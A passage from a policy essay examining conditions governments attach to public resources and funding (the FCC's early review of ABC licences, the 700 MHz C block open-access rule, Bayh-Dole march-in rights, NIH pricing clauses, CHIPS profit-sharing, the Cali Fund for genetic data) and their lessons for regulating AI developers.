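On 28 April that year the FCC ordered the Walt Disney Company, which owns ABC, to apply early to renew its stations' licences. The licences had two to five years left, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* (2026). The day before, President Trump and his wife had publicly called on ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host who often mocked the president. Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reports that no major broadcaster had received such an order in 50 years. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the order had nothing to do with Kimmel and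 was part of an investigation into whether Disney's diversity policies discriminated by race.

On 28 May, eight stations filed "under protest", and the FCC (2026) released a notice reminding all broadcasters of their public-interest obligations and giving its case for the public trustee model. It argued that television frequencies remain scarce and that the government has to pick one licensee for each channel in an area and exclude everyone else. Broadcasters accept the duty voluntarily in exchange for free use of spectrum that other companies pay billions for. Newspapers and streaming services have no such duty because the government does not choose who may run them.

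The idea that broadcasters are temporary trustees of a public resource explains reasonably well why a free licence can carry conditions, but it describes current licences less convincingly. The FCC almost always renews a licence, so in practice it is worth nearly as much as property. The notice mentions a 2017 auction that moved television frequencies to mobile internet services and raised $19.8 billion. About $10 billion went to broadcasters who gave up frequencies, and just over $7 billion was due to go to the Treasury. Broadcasters received more from the sale than the public did, which is odd if they were only temporary trustees.

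The notice also shows how vague the duty is. Stations must avoid conduct that "undermines the public trust in the broadcast service", but the notice does not define such conduct. Other instructions are exact, such as the requirement to list the time, date, duration and title of programmes that dealt with local issues. The penalties include fines, shorter licences, early renewal and a hearing at which the station could lose its licence. The FCC cites the Disney order as an example of early renewal.

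Broadcasters immediately objected to the Disney order. Curtis LeGeyt, head of the National Association of Broadcasters, called it "unprecedented" and said it created uncertainty for the whole industry. ABC argued that the FCC was using the licence review to suppress content the government disliked. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, accused the commission of a campaign of censorship. In an older constitutional objection, Randolph May, a communications lawyer whom Varona discusses, argued that Congress cannot give an agency the power to make law with so little guidance about what the law should be, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld the public-interest standard.

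Disney sued in August. *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the government told the court in September that the FCC had needed more information for its discrimination investigation. According to *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’* (Hearn, 2026), Carr said that Disney had sued too soon and in the wrong court, and that the commission had made no decision about the licences.

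Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licences on 25 November. "This is not a close case," she wrote (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven occasions in two years when Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over editorial decisions, and found that Disney had responded to every request in the diversity investigation. The finding about Disney weakens the FCC's explanation for the early review.

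Carr's argument about timing failed because the threat could do harm before any decision. Suppose a station is worth $500 million and its owner sees a 2 percent chance that an interview will lead to the loss of its licence. The expected loss is $10 million, so an owner who cared only about profit would drop the interview unless it was worth more than that. ABC's lawyers told the court that the network had made such choices. It put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and the talk show *The View* stopped hosting candidates before the autumn elections. ABC had an interest in emphasising the pressure, but the judge agreed that the reviews could intimidate an ordinary broadcaster.

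The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which halts the FCC's early review of ABC's station licences only while the case continues (Radio & Television Business Report, *COURT RULING HALTS FCC EARLY LICENSE REVIEW OF ABC STATIONS*, 2026). *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that the FCC plans to appeal. Even if Disney wins, it will have spent months defending licences that were not due for review until October 2028 at the earliest.

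The neglect that Varona described and the pressure on ABC both stem from a duty with no agreed content. The regulator decides when to enforce such a duty, so a friendly regulator can ignore it and a hostile one can use it to threaten any licensee it chooses. A law that required AI developers to serve the public interest or lose their licences, without defining the public interest, would give officials the same kind of influence over what chatbots say about politics. A duty to report a dangerous incident within a fixed number of days would leave officials much less discretion.

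### A specific duty with a price: the C block

Mobile carriers usually buy their frequencies at auction, so they can factor any duties into their bids. In 2008 the FCC auctioned frequencies that television stations were due to vacate in the switch to digital. One part, the C block, came with an open-access rule. The winner had to let customers use any compatible phone and any application on the network, and could not lock the phones it sold to its own service.

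Google had lobbied for four conditions and promised to bid at least $4.6 billion if the FCC adopted them all. The commission left out the two that would have opened the network to rival service providers and adopted the two about phones and applications. It set a minimum price of $4.6 billion and planned to auction the block again without these conditions if nobody offered that much. Google bid enough to meet the minimum, and Verizon then outbid it, paying about $4.7 billion for licences covering every state except Alaska.

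Frequency blocks differ in size and cover different numbers of people, so analysts compare prices per megahertz per person. The table gives approximate average prices for the four blocks that sold.

| Block | Size | Number of licences | Open-access rule | Price per megahertz per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 MHz | 176 | No | $1.16 |
| B | 12 MHz | 734 | No | $2.67 |
| C | 22 MHz | 12 | Yes | $0.77 |
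| E | 6 MHz | 176 | No | $0.74 |

The simplest way to estimate the cost of the open-access rule is to compare the C block's price with the B block's. The C block covered 22 megahertz, and the fifty states had about 281 million people at the 2000 census. At $0.77 per megahertz per person, that comes to about $4.8 billion, which is close to what Verizon paid. At the B block's price of $2.67, the C block would have sold for about $16.5 billion. On this estimate, the rule cost the Treasury about $11.7 billion.

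That is almost certainly far too high, because the blocks differed in other ways. The FCC divided the B block into 734 small licences, so that small carriers could bid for single areas and large ones could fill gaps. The C block came in twelve very large licences that few companies could afford. AT&T also already owned frequencies next to the B block, which made that block especially useful to it.

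The other blocks give much lower estimates. The gap with the A block is $0.39, or about $2.4 billion for the whole C block. The E block had no open-access rule and still sold for slightly less than the C block, which suggests the rule had no cost. Both comparisons are affected by other differences between the blocks. Buyers of A licences risked interference from a neighbouring television channel, and the E block lacked the paired frequencies that ordinary two-way mobile service used. The auction prices therefore cannot isolate the effect of the rule, which could lie anywhere in a wide range.

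Lower auction revenue is also different from a loss to society. If the rule reduced Verizon's bid by $2 billion, Verizon kept $2 billion that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. The loss to society would be any investment that the rule discouraged, minus the benefit to customers of being free to choose their phones and applications.

The FCC enforced the rule at least once. In 2012 Verizon paid $1.25 million to settle an investigation into whether it had got Google to remove apps that let customers share a phone's internet connection with other devices. The sum was tiny for Verizon, but the company also agreed to stop objecting to those apps.

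The ban on locked phones applied in full until 2019, when the FCC let Verizon lock new phones for 60 days to deter fraud. In January 2026 the commission waived the 60-day limit while it considered a common policy for all carriers. Verizon could then follow the industry's voluntary code, which lets a carrier keep a phone locked until the customer has paid for it. The waiver did not cover the rest of the open-access rule.

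Customers thus had some protection for nearly eighteen years, a better result than the public got from broadcasters' general promise. Anyone with a rival company's SIM card could check whether Verizon was complying. But the price Verizon paid for the licences reflected the ban, and it paid nothing extra when the FCC lifted the limit. A government that wants a specific duty to last could require in the licence that the holder pay for any later relief.

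### User data as a public resource

Social media companies do not hold broadcast licences, and free-speech law makes it hard for the US government to regulate what they carry. Napoli (2019), in *User Data as Public Resource*, looks for a solution in the history of broadcasting. American law allows the government to attach public-interest obligations to a media company's use of a public resource, such as spectrum or the land under public streets, even where those obligations restrict the company's speech. Napoli argues that the data platforms gather about their users are also a public resource once pooled on a massive scale, and that platforms should accept obligations in return because they make their money from this pool.

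The argument concerns pooled data because one person's data are worth little alone. In *Who should own your digital data?*, an opinion article in The Hill, Napoli warns that giving each user a property right could make the benefits of large collections harder to obtain. Collective ownership would keep the collection together and give the public a say in its use. In *Revisiting the Rationales for Media Regulation*, Napoli and Graf (2021) call the underlying idea a quid pro quo, meaning that a company owes something in return for what it has received.

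*The Public Trust in Data* (Huq, 2022) applies a different body of law, the public trust doctrine, to personal data. Under this doctrine, a US state holds certain natural resources, such as navigable waters, for its people and may not simply give them away. The doctrine limits what the government may do with a resource, whereas the public trustee model puts duties on the private company that uses it.

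Napoli's comparison with spectrum does not establish that user data are a public resource. Even if users jointly created the pool of data, people jointly create many things that the public does not own, such as a popular restaurant's reputation. Congress made spectrum a public resource by statute. Napoli gives reasons why a legislature should treat user data the same way, but until one does, platforms have not received anything from the public in the legal sense.

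A second difficulty is that Napoli wants the argument to provide a firmer legal basis for rules about disinformation and hate speech. Those rules govern content, and the ABC case illustrates how officials can misuse that kind of authority. The quid pro quo would be a safer basis for duties that have little to do with viewpoint, such as giving researchers access or paying a fee.

### Whether training data resemble spectrum

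Napoli wrote about records of what users do on a platform, but most commons-derived data are text, images and code that people published for others to read. His argument extends to these data only if four features of a broadcast licence carry over.

Many developers can train on the same text without using it up, so the government has no need to choose who may do so, and the scarcity reasoning in *Red Lion* does not apply. Server capacity is scarce, but that supports only a charge for heavy crawling. Chips and electricity are also scarce, but that is true whatever data a developer uses.

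The FCC notice exempts internet services from the broadcasters' duty because those services do not depend on the government to keep others out. Training on Wikipedia excludes nobody either, which also weakened the comparison with land. Napoli's original argument is stronger on this point because a platform can refuse to share its records of users' behaviour with competitors. Some of an AI developer's data are exclusive in the same way, including customers' chats and copies of websites that have since blocked crawlers. But the chats were never part of the commons, so the comparison with spectrum works best for the data least connected to the commons.

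The 1934 Act denied broadcasters ownership of their channels before television was a business. No similar statute covers the web, where most pages, including openly licensed ones, have private owners. Public-domain works belong to nobody, so the state cannot charge for their use or refuse permission. A legislature could try to declare the whole open web a public resource, but it would have to override the rights of many of the people it meant to help.

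If the FCC refuses to renew a licence, the station must stop broadcasting and someone else can use the frequency. A developer needs no government licence to read public web pages, and once it has trained a model, withdrawing permission to use the text would leave the weights unchanged. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable for anyone who keeps to their terms.

A government could require a licence to sell a powerful model or to run a very large training project, since it can actually withhold permission for either. The licence could require disclosure and testing, within the limits of free-speech law. But the sale or the computing power would trigger the requirement, so a developer that had never used commons-derived data would need the same licence. A licensed developer would also be as exposed as ABC was to an official with a grievance, unless the law specified in advance the grounds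 for withdrawing a licence.

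## Research grants and subsidies: conditions attached to public money

Governments also attach conditions to the money they give away. American federal agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research in fiscal year 2023. Universities and companies that receive such money may own their inventions in return for accepting certain duties. The history of these duties since 1980 shows which conditions agencies enforce and which they leave unused. This history is relevant to AI because some frontier developers now benefit from public contracts, land and tax relief.

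### Who owns an invention made with federal money

Before 1980 the federal government generally owned the inventions it had paid for. It held some 28,000 patents and had licensed very few of them, as Thomas Woodson recounts in Issues in Science and Technology's *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* The Bayh-Dole Act of that year let universities, small businesses and nonprofits keep their inventions, so that they would have a reason to find companies to develop them. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains what the owner must do in return:

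1. Report the invention to the agency that funded it, within two months of hearing about it from the inventor.
2. Decide whether to keep ownership, generally within two years.
3. Apply for a patent, typically within a year of that decision.
4. Try to bring the invention to market, and report periodically on the attempt.

The patent must state that federal money supported the work. A company that receives the exclusive right to sell the invention in the United States must manufacture it substantially there, unless the agency waives this requirement. The government keeps a free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. If the owner misses one of the first three deadlines, the agency can take ownership of the invention. A 2018 rule change removed the time limit on doing so.

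Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, recipients kept ownership of 56 percent of the inventions they reported, turned down ownership of 21 percent and were still deciding on most of the rest. They usually turned an invention down because they saw little commercial potential in it, so the government is left mostly with inventions that the recipients did not expect to sell.

### March-in rights

March-in rights are the government's power to make the owner of such a patent license it to someone else. The statute, printed in govinfo's *March-in rights*, gives the power to the agency that funded the invention and allows it on four grounds:

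- **Practical application.** The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to use, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
- **Health or safety.** The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- **Public use.** They are not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- **US manufacturing.** A company has broken its agreement to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained one.

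The agency must first write to the owner and try to settle the matter informally, according to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* If that fails, it issues a formal notice stating the facts. It can then order the owner to grant a licence on reasonable terms, and can grant one itself if the owner refuses. The owner has sixty days to challenge the decision in the Court of Federal Claims. If the order is based on practical application or public use, it has no effect until every appeal is over.

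GAO's *Intellectual Property* (February 2026) found that no agency had ever used this power. Agencies had received about a dozen petitions, most of them asking the health department to lower the price of a drug or other medical technology, and had refused them all. Several petitions concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year. Three of its patents came from federally funded research at the University of California. The petitioners argued that this price violated the Act's requirement to make inventions available on "reasonable terms".

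The health department answered a 2021 petition in March 2023. It said that Xtandi was widely available, and that march-in would not lower the price effectively because the procedure was long and the patents had only a few years left. Under the first reason, a drug that is on sale can satisfy the Act at almost any price. The second reason has some merit, since the patents were due to expire between May 2026 and August 2027, but the department had used up part of that time by taking more than a year to reply.

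The number of times agencies have used march-in rights may understate the effect of those rights. Several people told GAO that the power gives agencies leverage to get inventions onto the market, and the count leaves out owners who comply after a private warning. Nobody has measured how often owners do so.

### The 2023 proposal on drug prices

The four grounds do not mention price. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in a comment to the standards agency NIST that Congress therefore left price out. *Comments of James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI)*, from a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, relies instead on the Act's definition of practical application. Under that definition, an invention counts as applied only if its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". Price is one of the terms of a sale, so Love's reading fits the words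 well. But no court has ruled on the question, because no agency has ever marched in.

In December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that adopted a cautious version of Love's reading. It would have let an agency consider price when deciding whether an owner had achieved practical application, and when an owner was exploiting a health or safety need to charge an extreme and unjustified price. The guidance would not have been binding and did not define an unreasonable price. None of its three hypothetical drug cases treated price as a reason to march in. By December 2025 NIST had no timetable for finishing the guidance, and officials said agencies and others did not agree enough about it.

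About 91 percent of the 51,762 public comments supported the draft, but 98 percent of all comments repeated one of nine templates. Support was lower among the 1,022 people and organisations who wrote their own comments, of whom 656 (64 percent) were in favour. All 52 universities that commented opposed the draft. Most feared that companies would stop licensing university inventions if an agency could later object to the price.

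Even a stronger rule would have affected few drugs. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* found that 10.9 percent of the drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 had at least one patent from research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that could keep competitors out. But most drugs have several patents, and an agency can use march-in rights only on those that federal money helped produce. A competitor licensed to use one patent still cannot sell the drug if a privately funded patent also covers it. An academic study that GAO describes found that federally funded patents alone covered only 18 (2 percent) of the 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022.

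The same difficulty would be more severe for AI models. A right over one publicly funded component does not give others access to a product that also depends on many private ones. March-in rights also apply only to inventions, whereas a frontier developer's most valuable asset is usually its secret model weights.

### The threat to Harvard's patents

On 8 August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Harvard University that the government was starting the march-in process against it. Harvard had more than 5,800 patents and over 900 licences with industry, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*. Lutnick gave the university until 5 September to list every patent that came from federal grants and explain how it was using them.

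IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* reports the government's grounds. Lutnick said the department would investigate failures to report inventions and claim ownership on time, to give preference to American industry, and to take effective steps towards practical application. "Taxpayers deserve the benefit of the bargain," he wrote on X. The Act does impose these duties, and a university that neglects them can lose its rights.

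But Lutnick announced the process before he had the list of patents. The procedure calls for a private warning and an attempt at settlement before any formal notice, and JD Supra's analysis concludes that he did not follow it. *March-In Rights Revisited*, from the law firm Quarles, notes that much of what he demanded was already in iEdison, the online system through which universities report inventions. The statute also reserves march-in rights for the agency that funded the invention. On that wording, the Commerce Department could not itself march in on a patent from an NIH grant.

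The timing suggests a different motive. In April 2025 Harvard had rejected government demands for oversight of its hiring, admissions and student discipline. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026) describes the administration as then using every means it had against the university. The Stanford law professor Lisa Ouellette told Higher Ed Dive that the political motivation seemed clear, although this would be an odd punishment because many universities make no money on their patents. Justin Mendoza, whose organisation wants march-in rights used to lower drug prices, also thought the letter looked like an abuse because it was so vague. His objection carries extra weight because he would gain from a precedent.

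Lutnick may also have wanted revenue. According to *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025), he said in September 2025 that taxpayers should receive half the profit from university patents, starting with a few universities, and that he planned to write to the University of California too. The four grounds do not include raising money or punishing a university for its politics.

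According to Robertson's *US GAO march-in rule analysis angers both sides of debate* (2026), the department was still considering a first use of march-in rights in March 2026. Woodson wrote that summer that the government had never used them. The wider dispute continued in October, when the government asked an appeals court to restore its cuts to Harvard's research funding (Harvard Magazine, *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*, 2026).

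On 2 November 2026 Judge Myong Joun dismissed a government lawsuit for Harvard's admissions records because officials had not first shown that they could not get the university to comply voluntarily (quoted in Rahman 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*). The government may sue again. The ruling suggests how a patent case in the same dispute might go, since officials who skipped the informal stage of march-in would be open to a similar objection.

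The threat of march-in can harm Harvard even though the university has not lost a patent to it. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, an advocacy group for the Act, warned that licensing any federally supported university technology would become riskier. A company deciding whether to spend ten years developing a Harvard invention has to allow for the chance that a rival will also receive a licence. Forty-five years of disuse did not stop Lutnick from invoking the power against Harvard. The early review of ABC's broadcast licences followed a similar course.

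### The "reasonable pricing" clause

NIH tried a more direct approach to drug prices. From 1989 it put a pricing clause in essentially all its exclusive licences and its cooperative research and development agreements, under which company scientists work with government scientists. The clause required a product's price to bear a "reasonable relationship" to the public investment in it and to the public's health and safety needs (Antiviral Agents Bulletin, *PHS/NIH Abandons "Reasonable Pricing" Licensing/CRADA Policy*, 1995). It included no formula, so a company could not work out in advance what it would be allowed to charge.

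NIH (1994) counted 206 research agreements between 1986 and 1993, or about 26 a year, and held two expert forums on the complaints it was receiving. In April 1995 NIH removed the pricing clause. Its director, Harold Varmus, said a year-long review had indicated that the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without an offsetting benefit to the public. The number of agreements then rose steeply, which opponents of price conditions have cited since.

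KEI disputes this use of the numbers. Later totals include "materials" agreements, a simpler type in which a company mainly supplies NIH with a substance for research, so KEI (2023) separates these from the standard agreements. NIH's average budget was also 3.1 times as large in 2006 and 2007 as in the years of the clause. KEI (2021) calculates that NIH signed more standard agreements per billion dollars while the clause was in force than afterwards.

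Both sides can cite the same record. Suppose an agency with a budget of $10 billion signs 30 agreements a year under a pricing clause. After it drops the clause, its budget grows to $31 billion and it signs 60 a year. The number of agreements has doubled, but the number per billion dollars has fallen from 3 to 1.9.

KEI's measure is also flawed, because most of NIH's budget goes to universities, while these agreements involve the government's own laboratories. When Congress doubles university grants, the number of agreements per billion dollars falls even if companies are just as interested in signing them. A better test would compare NIH with federal laboratories that signed similar agreements without a pricing clause. Varmus had talked to companies and may well have been right that the clause deterred some of them, but we cannot tell how many from the totals alone.

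### Conditions that took effect

NIH had more success making research papers free to read. In 2005 it asked researchers to put copies of their papers in a public online archive, and few did. Congress made this compulsory in 2008 but allowed a delay of up to twelve months after publication. From 2013 NIH held back the next year's instalment of a grant if papers from it were missing from the archive, and compliance improved. Since July 2025 researchers have had to make new papers free on the day of publication.

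The duty to deposit papers is easy to meet and to check. A grant officer can look up whether a paper is in the archive before releasing the money, and nobody has to decide what would be reasonable or start a legal case. The duty to share data has proved harder. Since 2023 NIH has required applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, but an officer can check that a plan exists much more easily than that a laboratory has shared everything it promised.

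Chip subsidies apply a similar approach to profits. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Commerce Department offered $39 billion for factories in the United States and paid it out as companies reached agreed milestones. A company that received more than $150 million had to pay the government part of any cash flow that exceeded its own projections by more than an agreed margin, up to 75 percent of the subsidy. Suppose a company receives $400 million, projects a cash flow of $5 billion, and agrees to pay a tenth of anything above $6 billion. If the cash flow reaches $8 billion, the company owes $200 million, and it could owe at most $300 million. The formula also discourages companies from understating their prospects to get a larger subsidy.

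Such a term binds the company only as long as the government wants to keep it. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. As part of the deal it dropped the profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid. Factories also take years to become profitable, so the chip programme is better evidence that companies will sign such terms than that the terms raise money.

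The comparison with march-in rights and the pricing clause suggests that an effective condition has three features. It is specific enough for the recipient to know what it requires. It applies automatically, so no official has to choose a target. And someone checks compliance when a payment is due, while the government can still withhold money. The reporting deadlines in the Bayh-Dole Act have only some of these features. They are exact, but GAO has found that some patents omit or misdescribe federal support, and the funding agency has usually paid for the research by the time anyone notices.

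Woodson would extend automatic profit-sharing to all federally funded inventions. A start-up would pay nothing until it had recovered its costs, then perhaps 5 to 10 percent of net profits until it had repaid some multiple of the public investment. Very successful companies would then pay perhaps 20 percent of their profits until the patents expired. One of Woodson's examples is PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that grew out of federally funded research and became the basis of Google's search engine.

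The Senate's version of the 1980 bill contained a repayment rule, but the final law left it out. The Bayh-Dole Coalition says federal agencies had concluded the rule would deter companies from licensing inventions. Joseph Allen, who worked on the bill as a Senate aide and now runs the coalition, rejects a newer suggestion that the government manage research like a venture fund as "a profoundly bad idea" (*Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, 2026). Stephen Ezell, of a technology policy think tank, argues that the government already collects 20 times more in tax from university research parks than it would get from half of all university royalties. Woodson's plan avoids some of the risk by exempting young companies, but it would be hard to determine how much of Google's profit today comes from PageRank.

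### Support for frontier developers

All these duties arise from public support, regardless of where a model's training data came from. A developer that used a data centre on federal land could owe duties for the land even if it trained only on licensed books. Training on Wikipedia in a private building would create no duties on this basis.

Several kinds of support could carry conditions:

| Public support | Condition that would suit it | Main limit |
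|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centres | Government testing of models trained there | Covers only those sites |
| Time on public supercomputers | Publication of the weights or the results | Leading developers have their own chips |
| Restricted government datasets | Audits of how the developer uses and protects the data | Does not apply to data that are free to all |
| Government contracts | Test results and incident reports for the model supplied | The company can refuse the contract |
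| Tax exemptions | Proof each year that the developer has published its safety reports | The company can build in another state |

The United States briefly attached such a condition to the use of federal land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres, on the condition that developers help the government evaluate the national-security risks of models on those sites. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, and the next day the Energy Department named four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants. A president can revoke a condition created by executive order before any developer has had to meet it, so a legislature that wants a lasting condition would need to put it in a statute or a signed lease.

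In Europe, public computing time has come with a duty to share results. In 2024, four European start-ups won a share of €1 million and eight million hours on EU supercomputers to train language models. They had to release the models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings. These terms suited small companies without enough chips, but would do little to attract a developer that already has several hundred thousand.

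An agency can attach conditions to government data only when it can restrict access to them. Court decisions and federal reports are free to everyone, so an agency can't offer access in exchange for a developer taking on a duty. But an agency can refuse access to health records and unpublished laboratory results, so it could require security checks, a record of which models used the data, and a share of any useful results. Although the public supplies these data, the developer's duty comes from the agreement it signed to get them.

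Contracts reach the leading companies more directly. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some of this work uses "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that, as Woodson explains, fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act, so the public gets only the rights that officials negotiate. A buyer that will depend on a model has an obvious reason to ask for test results and prompt incident reports, but less reason to demand that the company open the weights to the public.

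Purchasing conditions can also be as vague as the broadcasters' duty to serve the public interest. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Neutrality would be hard for a vendor to prove, so officials again have wide discretion. The Supreme Court set one limit on funding conditions in a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS. It held that the government may define what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme.

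The conditions a government can attach to its support depend on how much the developer would lose by refusing it. If a lease of federal land saves a company $50 million compared with its next-best site, the company would accept outside testing that costs $5 million, but not a duty to publish weights that would cost it $2 billion in sales. Support on this scale could secure audits, safety disclosure and perhaps a modest payment from the developer, but not open access to a frontier model. A developer with enough private money could avoid every condition by turning the support down.

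## Genetic data and public-domain works: payment for using shared resources

Broadcasters and grant recipients accepted conditions because the government could withhold a frequency or a payment. Governments have no such leverage over most text on the open web, since anyone can copy it without asking. The same is true of genetic sequences in public databases and works whose copyright has expired, but governments have tried to collect money for commercial use of both.

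### The Cali Fund

The Convention on Biological Diversity is a 1992 treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. It recognises each state's sovereign rights over its natural resources, so a company that wants to collect a plant or soil microbe abroad may need the country's consent and may have to share what it earns. But once a scientist has sequenced the organism's DNA and posted the result in a public database, any company can download it and use it to develop a medicine or skin cream without signing an agreement. The treaty's members call such data digital sequence information.

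In November 2024, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) met in Cali, Colombia, and created a fund to collect payments from companies that use genetic sequence data. CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), the decision that set out the scheme, covers companies that benefit directly or indirectly from the data. The sectors it lists include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, and AI services related to genetic sequences. A company should contribute 1 percent of its profit or 0.1 percent of its revenue each year if its three-year averages exceed at least two of the thresholds of $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public databases, universities and public research institutes are not expected to pay.

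A company that pays receives a certificate, which means it is not expected to pay more under the scheme for that year. At least half of the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities, where national law and circumstances allow.

Payment is voluntary. Some negotiating drafts used "shall" and "will", according to Dwyer (2025) in *Revealed*, but the final text says only that companies "should" contribute. Many African and Latin American countries wanted a binding rule. The decision invites governments to encourage payment through their own laws, but an adviser at the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said in October 2026 that no country had such a law or was discussing one.

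The fund opened in February 2025 and received its first contribution, of $1,000, that November. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reports that the British government called it a "major milestone". By 20 October 2026 the fund had received a total of $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) names the three contributors as the British firms TierraViva AI and Prozomix and the Belgian firm E-BIOM. Two other companies had pledged a combined $3,571.

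### What a company would owe

Suppose a company sells an AI model that it trained on sequences from public databases to design enzymes. Its assets average $100 million, its sales $200 million and its profit $50 million, so it exceeds all three thresholds. One percent of its profit is $500,000, and 0.1 percent of its revenue is $200,000. The decision doesn't specify who chooses between the two amounts, but a company free to choose would pay $200,000.

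The two rates give the same sum when profit is a tenth of revenue. If the company's profit fell to $10 million, it would owe $100,000 on profit and would choose that instead. It could owe nothing in a year without profit. In *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (2026), Makowska-Curran modelled 21,690 eligible companies and found that payments in most sectors would rise and fall with profits. Most pharmaceutical companies would pay based on revenue, which makes their contributions steadier but leaves the fund heavily dependent on one industry.

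The sum also depends on which revenue counts. If only a quarter of the company's sales came from products that used genetic sequences, applying the rate to those products alone would cut the bill from $200,000 to $50,000. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* put this choice to ministers at the treaty's next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026. Charging only for products that use the data seems fairer to a company with many other products, but someone has to decide which products those are. This is difficult because a researcher may compare one candidate drug with thousands of sequences without recording which of them mattered. AI developers would have the same difficulty working out which answers depended on Wikipedia. A rate on all revenue avoids this problem but doesn't try to match payment to use.

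### Why so few companies pay

A 2024 analysis for the treaty's secretariat estimated that the fund could raise between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Makowska-Curran put the figure at $3.6 billion with full participation and about $0.9 billion under "realistic voluntary uptake". Receipts over the first twenty months were less than a hundred-thousandth of that $0.9 billion annual estimate, so the assumption about uptake has so far been far too optimistic. The fund is still young, and Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that the small total alone doesn't show it has failed.

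Landry also offered the most convincing explanation for the total, that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Dwyer estimates that the drug maker AstraZeneca would owe between £41 million and £66 million a year. If it paid, its rivals could still use the same databases for free. British officials invited AstraZeneca and its competitor GSK to be among the first contributors, according to emails that Dwyer obtained. AstraZeneca said it was still assessing its position, and GSK said it was waiting for clarification.

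Companies give other reasons too. Some want safeguards on how the fund spends the money, and some fear that national authorities will not recognise its certificates and will charge them again. Better drafting could address both concerns, but it would not satisfy the British industry's trade association, which told the government that companies must stay free to decide whether and how much to pay. The association also urged Britain to discourage other countries from writing the scheme into national law.

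The 2024 decision tells database operators to keep to open-access principles and to inform users that they may owe a contribution, although the operators could in principle refuse downloads to companies that had not paid. GSK proposed that organisations using the databases pay a subscription tiered by size. This would provide a way to collect payment, but it would also restrict access to data that scientists now download freely. The head of the international drug makers' federation opposed any further conditions on scientists' access, according to Devex's *Industry groups say Cali Fund for biodiversity not the right approach*. The consultancy ICF compared a subscription, a flat fee and a compulsory levy on profits for the British government. It expected all three to reduce innovation somewhat, with the levy doing the least harm and raising nearly £64 million a year from large British companies.

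Nobody can test these predictions on the Cali Fund, because the data are as open as before and $7,085 is too little to have changed any company's research budget.

### Who would receive the money

A fund that doesn't trace each use needs some other rule for dividing its income. One option is to pay the countries where the sequenced organisms came from. Makowska-Curran calculates that a formula giving priority to recorded origin would send nearly half of the money to wealthy research economies and 6.4 percent to African states. According to the 2024 decision, records of origin are often incomplete or unrepresentative. Changing the formula's mathematical form, while keeping its stated weights, could move up to 13 percentage points of the money away from Western countries.

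CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision submitted by the Yerevan conference's president, leaves origin out of its interim formula. It would give $75 million of the first $150 million to developing countries and those in economic transition. It would split $15 million of that equally, weight $7.5 million toward countries with lower incomes, and allocate $52.5 million by a biodiversity index. The other $75 million would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, with nine-tenths of it going to those outside developed countries.

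The draft allows no interim payments until the fund holds $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had received. It also reaffirms the two rates. A working group would consider which revenue to count, then report to the next conference. Countries agreed on all the main negotiating texts in Yerevan, and the next conference will be in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

### Virus samples and the influenza framework

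The World Health Organization (WHO) has had more success with influenza viruses, which it shares in physical form. The viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent ones. National laboratories send samples to a WHO-coordinated network, which studies them and supplies suitable viruses to manufacturers. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had learned that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain and feared that Indonesians would be unable to afford the vaccine.

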